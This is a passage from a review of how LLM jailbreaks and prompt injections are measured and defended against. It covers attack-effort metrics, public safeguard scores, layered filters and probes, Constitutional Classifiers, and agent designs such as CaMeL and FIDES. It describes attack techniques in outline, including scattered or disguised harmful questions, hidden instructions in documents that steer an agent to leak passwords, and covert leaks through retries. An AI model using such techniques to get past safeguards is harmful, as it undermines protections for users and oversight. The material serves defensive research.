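Other researchers have proposed measures of effort that don't depend on a price. The simplest is the number of calls, or messages sent to the target model. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives every attack the same number of calls per request and plots its success rate as that number grows. On a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, an attack guided by a second language model had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for an attack that only tried random variations. After 100 calls, the random attack was ahead, with 96.0% compared with 91.5%. The ranking of attacks therefore depends on how many calls the evaluator allows, just as it depends on the perturbation budget for images.

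An evaluator can count calls to any model, including one whose size is secret. Attackers may also run out of calls, because companies limit them and may suspend accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) discount successes that needed many calls, because each call gives the company another chance to notice the attack. They chose the size of the discount, up to a maximum of 20%, without testing how often real monitoring detects attackers. One of their attacks always used its full allowance of calls, so its score fell by the maximum on all three models. The discount would be more useful if it were based on a measured chance of detection per call.

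Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count computing operations instead, which brings back the "work factor" of traditional computer security. They add up the operations used by the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the grader, and report how many it takes on average for half of the requests to succeed. Here is the effect of model size in one family, in trillions of operations:

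| Model | Attack that follows gradients | Attack that uses fixed templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much computation against the larger model as against the smaller one, but the template attack took less than three times as much. Some of the increase is because each run of a larger model takes more computation. An attacker would choose the method that takes less computation, so the 20-fold increase offers little protection.

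Safety training had similarly uneven effects. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a four-billion-parameter model with a version that its developers had trained further for safety. Two attacks needed somewhat more computation against the safety-trained version. But the gradient attack, which never reached 50% success on the original within the allowed number of steps, reached it on the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations. The computation needed also varied with the kind of harm, by a factor of about five for the template attack on the safety-trained model.

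All these amounts are tiny in absolute terms. The largest in the table is about 2^49 operations, compared with the 2^128 that cryptographers aim for, and even the gradient attack took only one to three minutes per request on a single graphics card. The amount of computation can be used to rank attacks on small open models, but amounts this small would not deter anyone. This measure also cannot be calculated exactly for closed models, whose size is secret, and it leaves out the attacker's time.

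Researchers can also compare a defended model with the same model undefended. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) divide the average effort spent on each request by the attack success rate to get the effort per successful jailbreak, then divide the defended model's figure by the undefended model's. Their defence trains a model to reason about where a conversation is heading before it answers. Across seven attacks that work over many messages or attempts, it multiplied the effort per successful jailbreak by between 3.1 and 122.

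The figure of 122 is less reliable than it looks because it depends on so few successes. Under that attack, successes fell from 104 of 120 requests (86.7%) to two (1.7%). A third success would have cut the multiple to about 80, and having none would have made it infinite. Miah and colleagues did not design an attack against their own defence either, and they warn that someone who knew its format might get around it. Their results for a separate, single-message attack show how a defence's advantage can shrink as an attacker makes more attempts. After three attempts, the attack had succeeded on 11.7% of requests with the defence and 67.5% without it, a nearly sixfold difference. After ten, the rates were 38.3% and 90.8%.

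None of these measures accounts for skilled labour, which may be an attacker's scarcest resource. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured expert time instead. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it compared two models released six months apart. Its testers needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one. Expert time is easy to understand, and measuring it covers the adaptive attacks that automated tests often omit. But the results depend heavily on who the experts are and what they learned from earlier models, so two teams could report very different times for the same system. A small team also produces only a few measurements.

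### Current public scores

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes regular results for new models. Gray Swan is a company that runs public competitions in breaking AI systems and uses the attacks that people submit as a source for its private benchmarks. Two of these benchmarks test help with chemical and biological weapons, and their score is the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. These are the figures for three models from November 2026:

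| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

At 2.9% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts if every attempt were equally likely to work. If some attempts were more likely to work than others, that chance would be lower. A model could have these scores and still have no universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's sense, because a break counts here even if it works only once, on one request.

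Gray Swan's competition of November 2026 drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8% per message. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants achieved any breaks. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, and if every message had a 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone who sent that many would have succeeded. Skill and persistence clearly varied a great deal, so the average rate describes neither the best attackers nor a typical one. The rate also counts each message as an attempt, so an attack that succeeds on its tenth message adds nine failures.

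*Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduced the firm's Safety Index on 1 December. The index ranks 56 models using five evaluations, four of them public. The fifth, which the firm developed, tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when common adversarial techniques are used. The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on the refusals.

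The index also counts false refusals, so it can rank models differently from a test of safeguards alone. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% and answers 98%. The safeguards test would rank A first. If refusing harmful requests had twice the weight of answering harmless ones, the index would score A at 86 and B at 96.

The two organisations also test different things. Gray Swan reports chemical and biological misuse separately, whereas the Safety Index also covers offensive hacking, self-harm and child safety, so a model with strong protection in biology and weak protection elsewhere could do well on Gray Swan's tests and badly on the Safety Index. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to them than to the public evaluations in the Safety Index.

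Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, including any filters, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is realistic because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. Part of any gap between closed and open models in the index therefore comes from the filters rather than from how the models respond.

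## Why are safeguards layered, and how much does each layer add?

The filters around a closed model are usually part of a larger set of safeguards, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains it with the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up.

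Developers layer safeguards because no single one is reliable. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports tests of Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content. The classifier missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of the injected instructions in AgentDojo, and it wrongly blocked about 10% of harmless items on each test.

Different mechanisms may also miss different attacks. A harmful-content filter may find nothing to flag in an injected instruction to forward an email, but a fixed rule against sending mail to unknown addresses would stop it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends combining such limits on an agent's actions with learned filters that reduce the remaining risk. Layers also make an attacker fail more often before succeeding, which gives the company more chances to notice.

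### A typical stack

A chatbot that could give dangerous technical help might have five layers:

1. **Model training.** The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and may remove dangerous material from its training text.
2. **Input filter.** A separate classifier reads the user's message and can block it before the model answers.
3. **Activation monitor.** A probe, which is a very small classifier, reads the model's internal activations while it writes.
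4. **Output filter.** Another classifier reads the answer as it appears and can stop it partway.
5. **Account enforcement.** The company looks for accounts that keep triggering the filters, and investigates or suspends them.

Two measures within the same layer can also complement each other. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering a model's training text and then adding circuit-breaking training protected better than filtering alone against attacks that put examples in the prompt and attacks on the model's activations.

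### Why miss rates rarely multiply

Suppose one layer misses a share p1 of attacks and another misses a share p2. If both layers examine the same inputs, the share that gets past both is

p1·p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is what independent layers would let through. The second is the extra share that gets through because the layers tend to miss the same attacks. For two layers that each miss 10%:

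| Correlation ρ | Share of attacks that pass both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10% |

The second layer stops 90% of the attacks that pass the first if the two layers' misses are independent, but only 36% if those misses have a correlation of 0.6.

Overlap between layers reduces false refusals. If any layer can block a request, a harmless request gets an answer only when every layer lets it through. Two layers that each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests will together block 9.75% if their errors are independent, but only 5% if they block the same requests. A layer that differs from the others may therefore stop more attacks but also block more harmless requests.

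### Do safeguards miss the same attacks?

Researchers were already sceptical of combining weak defences when the field still focused on images. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, put three detectors around a CIFAR-10 classifier and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. They combined the classifier and detectors into a single function and ran a gradient attack on it. The ℓ2 change needed to fool the system rose only from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still invisible. Images made to evade one of the detectors also evaded the other two 51% and 92% of the time. Each detector was weak, so the experiment doesn't rule out useful combinations of stronger ones.

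More recent evidence suggests that the kind of mechanism matters. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before it carries them out. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules. The others were language models acting as judges. These are the results for two of the pairs on 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked:

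| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected to pass both if independent | Actually passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = log(share that passes both) ÷ log(geometric mean of the two miss rates).

For the two judges in the table, this is log(0.052) ÷ log(0.105), or about 1.3. When Yang counted only outright blocks as catches, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

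A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that stacks combining three judges with the original rules had missed.

None of these tests involved an attacker who adapted to the safeguards. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set they were not designed for. The near-independence of rules and judges is therefore good evidence about ordinary errors but weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

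### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use attacks that adapt. They argue that earlier work had confused three quantities:

- **Shared vulnerability of requests.** The evaluator attacks each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it, and checks whether the same harmful requests succeed.
- **Shared failure on a prompt.** The evaluator gives both safeguards the same prompt and checks whether both miss it. The correlation formula applies to this case.
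- **Success against the assembled stack.** The evaluator attacks all the safeguards together, in the order in which they would run.

Attack success rates measured against two filters separately cannot substitute for the rate against both together, because an attacker might get the same request past each filter with different prompts even though no single prompt gets past both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. Their main attack was a genetic search, which recombines stock framing sentences and keeps the combinations that work best. In a second attack, another language model read the target's replies and rewrote the prompt. The table shows how often each attack succeeded with one safeguard in place, and how many of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered:

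| Safeguard | How it works | Genetic search | Rewriting attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks unusual surface patterns | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the model's input | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
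| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Answers altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and answer with a separate model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The rewriting attack got past the guard model about six times as often as the genetic search did. An evaluator who had run only the genetic search would have greatly overestimated the guard model, which looked almost sufficient by itself in that test. Extra effort cannot explain the difference, because the rewriting attack typically tried 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard model flagged the genetic search's stock sentences as a jailbreak, whereas the rewritten requests looked harmless.

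Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so any two safeguards will appear to fail together to some extent. To control for this when measuring diversity, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search three times with no safeguard and compared which requests succeeded. The average correlation between runs was 0.620.

For the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest was only 0.026 above the control, whose three values ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. The typical uncertainty interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. No pair was distinguishable from the control, so the experiment found no measurable diversity between these mechanisms. Differences in request difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation.

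The result doesn't show that the safeguards share a specific weakness or that they fail independently. Pairs that included the guard model had correlations near zero only because that model blocked almost everything, leaving few misses to compare.

When the seven safeguards were tested on the same 800 attack prompts, four returned the model's ordinary answer to at least 770 of them. Two of those four blocked nothing, so their failures had a correlation of exactly 1. This correlation reflects how rarely their thresholds triggered and is not evidence of a shared blind spot.

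Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the assembled stack. Without the guard model, the six remaining safeguards together let 57.3% of requests succeed, compared with 64.7% for the best of the six alone. Multiplying the six success rates in the table would have predicted about 14%. A more careful estimate, the share of requests that had succeeded against every safeguard separately, was also too low, at 47.3%. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

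### How false refusals accumulate

Under the genetic search, 2.3% of requests succeeded against all seven safeguards together, compared with 3.0% against the guard model alone. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, but false refusals rose from 26% with the guard model to 83% with the full stack.

Testing the layers separately would not have predicted how many harmless prompts the full stack refused. Of the 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone. The full stack refused those 60 and another 23. Two of the safeguards change what the model reads, so in the stack, the model and the other layers received inputs that the separate tests had never produced. On 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal, the predicted refusal rate was 90% and the measured rate was 99.5%.

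Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because these prompts are harder cases than typical requests. One set, for example, consists of harmless counterparts to the harmful requests. The extra layers might also help more against the rewriting attack, which got past the guard model more often.

The study's main limitation is its choice of models. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested Vicuna-7B and repeated the tests on Llama 2 7B Chat. Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. On Llama 2, the six-layer stack again did worse than predicted, letting through 6.3% instead of 1.3%. But that model refused half of the matched harmless prompts even without safeguards, so its results could not show how refusals accumulate. The correlation method also needs safeguards that fail fairly often, so it is least informative about the strong filters that matter most.

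### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has the best-documented stack of safeguards on a commercial model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an input filter and an output filter that complement the model's own safety training. The developers write a constitution, a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, which might allow explanations of household chemicals but forbid help with purifying restricted ones. A language model then generates examples of both kinds, and automated steps translate, paraphrase and disguise them. The developers train the filters on the results, so they can cover a new danger by changing the list and retraining.

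Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype safeguarded model. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

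Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different layers in place:

| Layers in place | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

The output filter stopped about three-quarters of the successful attacks that remained after the input filter. Most prompts failed even on the unprotected model because participants had heavily changed the questions to get past the filters. They had also written the prompts for the complete system, so the table doesn't show how well an attacker would do against a system with fewer safeguards after adapting to it.

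A later version had much smaller drawbacks. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of real traffic than the model without filters and needed 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also reports a public demonstration in February 2025, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. Four participants then got all eight questions answered, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

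### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that attackers used to exploit a gap between the input and output filters. Some scatter pieces of a harmful question through a computer program for the model to reassemble. Others have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The input filter receives only harmless-looking pieces, and the output filter receives an answer that makes little sense without the question.

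An "exchange classifier" closes this gap by reading the answer together with the question. It took 50% more compute to run than the two filters it replaced, so Cunningham and colleagues added an earlier check that uses less compute. In the final version, a probe scores every exchange using the protected model's activations. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

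A probe takes little compute because it uses activations the protected model has already calculated. For one model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

The probe also picks up different information about an exchange than a classifier does. On about 7,000 earlier attack attempts, its scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. These were old attacks, so the test doesn't show whether the advantage would last against someone who targeted the combination.

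Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions with human testers. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
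| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Compute use clearly fell, by a factor of about 40 compared with the exchange classifier. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

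Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. No jailbreak got answers to all eight questions. None did against the two-classifier version during its official test either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The low refusal rate is partly due to how the layers are combined. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, any filter could block a request, so each layer added its own false refusals. Anthropic's probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier instead of blocking it, and most of that traffic then goes through. However, an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier, which makes this arrangement less secure.

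### Are correlated layers still worth having?

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first one misses. In the earlier example, two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker needs ten attempts on average to get past one layer. Adding a second layer raises this to about 16 if the two layers' misses have a correlation of 0.6, and to 100 if their misses are independent.

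The attacker's extra failed attempts are more useful if the company acts on them. If it suspends an account after five attempts, the attacker's chance of success before suspension is 41% with one layer, 28% with two correlated layers and 5% with two independent ones. The attacker may be able to open new accounts, so the company also has to connect related attempts across accounts. Methods for doing this are new and have weaknesses, as *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) reports.

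Layers can also make a successful jailbreak less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scatter the question and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The gap between these results suggests that future attacks might reduce accuracy less.

Experiments with adaptive attacks support a modest version of this argument. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested a combination of input safeguards and a critic that checks the model's answers. The combination reduced attack success from 34.0% to 9.7% for fixed attacks, and from 74.3% to 45.0% for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker could keep trying. The success rate for adaptive attacks was 11.7 points lower than with the best single safeguard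 tested.

More layers don't always give more protection. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), adaptive prompt injections succeeded in 8.0% of runs against both a stack of four defences and a different stack of two. The larger stack also failed on a legitimate transaction that each of its defences had allowed when used alone.

The argument that layers help by making attacks take more effort is weakest for universal jailbreaks. The first attacker has to work to find one, but anyone who gets a copy can use it immediately, until the company notices and blocks it. Alotaibi and Ahmed also review research in which attackers defeated pipelines by breaking their stages in sequence.

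### Testing the whole stack

Since layers interact, an evaluator has to attack the system that users will actually face. FAR.AI's leaderboard does this for commercial services with fixed attacks. A fuller test would add adaptive attacks by people who know every layer. It would also do the following:

- Use at least two very different kinds of attack.
- Attack the system again with each layer removed in turn. Attackers need time to adapt to each version, because a prompt written for the full stack may not be the best one against a smaller stack.
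- Repeat the runs, so that random variation in the attack doesn't look like an effect of the safeguards.
- Measure false refusals on the assembled stack, using both ordinary traffic and harmless requests on sensitive subjects.
- Repeat the test after changing a layer, its threshold or the order in which the layers run.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as stopping an attack. One of Yang's judges often referred actions to a human reviewer. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a referral counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it did not. The lower figure is fair only if someone reviews the referred actions.

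Some failures are ordinary software faults that testing the layers separately would miss. In the 2025 prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. One participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to this bug. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a stack of four defences for an agent's memory in which one component could no longer reach the stored data and failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, but a silent failure could have passed for a valid result.

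Account enforcement is the hardest layer to test, because a study that invites people to attack a system usually can't suspend them for it. In the 2025 demonstration, Anthropic didn't update its classifiers or act against people who triggered them repeatedly, though it could have done both in a real service. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays people to look for universal jailbreaks in deployed systems, and one of its stated aims is to test whether the company's monitoring detects them.

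## Can a system be designed so that a fooled model does little harm?

Filters and refusal training are meant to stop attacks from fooling the model. Developers of agents can also assume that some attacks will succeed, and limit what a fooled model can do. This suits prompt injection, because the harm usually comes from an action, such as sending an email or making a payment. Ordinary software carries out these actions and can be written to block them.

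Prompt injection works because the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page reach a language model in one sequence of tokens. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and values separately, so that a customer's name cannot be run as a command. Language models have no separate input for data. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls this an architectural problem that a better system prompt cannot remove.

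### Training models to separate instructions from data

Some researchers try to train the model itself to separate instructions from data. StruQ marks each in the prompt and trains the model to follow only the instructions. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to an injected one.

*ASIDE* (2025) changes how the model represents its input. The deployer marks which text is data, as an email provider might do with incoming messages. The model then rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so the same word has a different embedding when it is marked as data. In tests of eight angles on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees gave the best separation score, 71.4%. The rotation is always applied to marked text, but training determines how the network responds to it, so the model may still follow instructions in the data.

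All three methods make successful attacks less likely without ruling them out. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks almost always got past StruQ and MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves the model unchanged and restructures the system around it. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its three parts:

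- A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short Python program. It never sees what the tools return.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and answers questions about it, but cannot use tools.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks every tool call against the security policies.

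Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's report and email the summary to Dana. The report contains a hidden instruction to search the mailbox for passwords and send them to Eve. An ordinary agent reads the report and then decides what to do next, with the attacker's text in its context. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The planning model writes a program with three steps: read the report, ask the quarantined model to summarise it, and email the result to Dana.
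2. The interpreter reads the report and stores it in a variable, which it marks as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the report, including the hidden instruction. Even if the attack fools it completely, all it can do is return text.
4. The interpreter stores that text as the summary and records that it came from the report.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks that the recipient came from the user's request and that Dana may see the report.

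The program contains no step that searches the mailbox, so Eve gets no passwords. But Dana may receive a summary that the attacker wrote, perhaps one that says the supplier passed every inspection.

The policies matter more if the user asks the assistant to send the report to "the contact named in it". The program must get the recipient from the report, where the hidden instruction can supply Eve's address. The system would follow its plan exactly and still send the report to Eve. A policy requiring recipients to come from a trusted source would block the email or refer it to the user.

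### What an attacker can still change

Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's main guarantee "control-flow integrity". The agent can make only the tool calls that its program provides for, and the program depends only on trusted information. If developers add policies, the interpreter also blocks any call that violates them. Both guarantees assume that the user's request is trustworthy, so they do not cover jailbreaks or malicious text that a user pastes into a prompt.

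An attacker can still corrupt the content of an allowed action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that drafts a reply to an attacker's email. If the quarantined model has also read private messages, an injected instruction could make it hide their contents in the draft using invisible characters.

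Untrusted data can also determine which of a program's existing branches the interpreter follows. This is a serious problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because their plans need a branch for every situation that might arise. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The agents' plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. In one of the paper's attacks, part of an advertisement was disguised as a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

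The interpreter's tracking can have gaps too. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it. If a secret bank balance causes the program to skip a change, the variable keeps its public label even though its value now reveals something about the balance. They also found that CaMeL does not track the loop that retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

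Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

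### Results on AgentDojo

The benchmark in *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 ordinary tasks and, in its original version, 629 attack tests. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare defences on it using OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 0% |

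The CaMeL figures come from its developers, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them. CaMeL reportedly multiplies input tokens by about 2.8 and output tokens by about 2.7.

Developers of rival defences measured a larger loss of usefulness when they ran CaMeL. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL, running on the smaller GPT-4o mini, completed 30% of tasks, less than half as many as an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and that none of 629 attacks succeeded.

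Bhagwatkar and colleagues developed the Sanitizer, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs. It matched CaMeL's 0% attack success rate and completed more tasks. But this score shows only that the Sanitizer caught the attacks in the test, whereas CaMeL's design prevents any injected text from adding a tool call to the plan. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak.

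Newer models make this weakness more obvious. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. They warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. Across five models, the average success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with separate channels between agents.

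Stronger models also lose less usefulness. On another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, adding CaMeL cut task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues used no security policies in any of these tests, so the losses come only from planning in advance.

Policies can reduce task completion much more. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of the 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without policies and 18 with them. The sample is small, but the drop was large for both models.

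Garby and colleagues also examined how much of the security comes from the plan alone. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a plan for that task. The other 47 combinations are a better test of policies. In those, three of 141 attacks succeeded against CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 when it ran without policies, and none succeeded when policies were added.

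### Tracking information with labels

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives labels a larger role. It attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

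Ordinary software then applies two basic rules:

- An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if its decision depends on trusted data alone.
- An agent may send information only to people on its list of readers.

Some tools need to meet only one of the rules. This lets a user deliberately share a private document with someone new, but an injected instruction still cannot make the agent share it.

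In a simple agent, reading one untrusted email makes every later decision untrusted, so the software blocks most later actions. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted text with a variable name, which the planning model can pass to a tool or a quarantined model without reading the text. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the planning model in FIDES chooses one action at a time. It can read the text behind a variable if necessary, but if that text is untrusted, its later decisions become untrusted too.

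These are Costa and colleagues' results with GPT-4o in AgentDojo's four environments. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark had misjudged:

| Agent | Policy checks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary | yes | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES | no | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
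| FIDES | yes | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text helped the agent finish more tasks under those checks, except in the travel tasks, where the checks already allowed many tools to run on untrusted data.

The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company deploying an agent would have no such list and could label a dangerous source as trusted. The guarantee also covers only direct flows of information. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, could infer part of a secret.

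### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose simpler designs for agents with narrow jobs. They start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the attacker controls the request |
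| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for that document |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only through variables | Change what the variables contain |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program uses |
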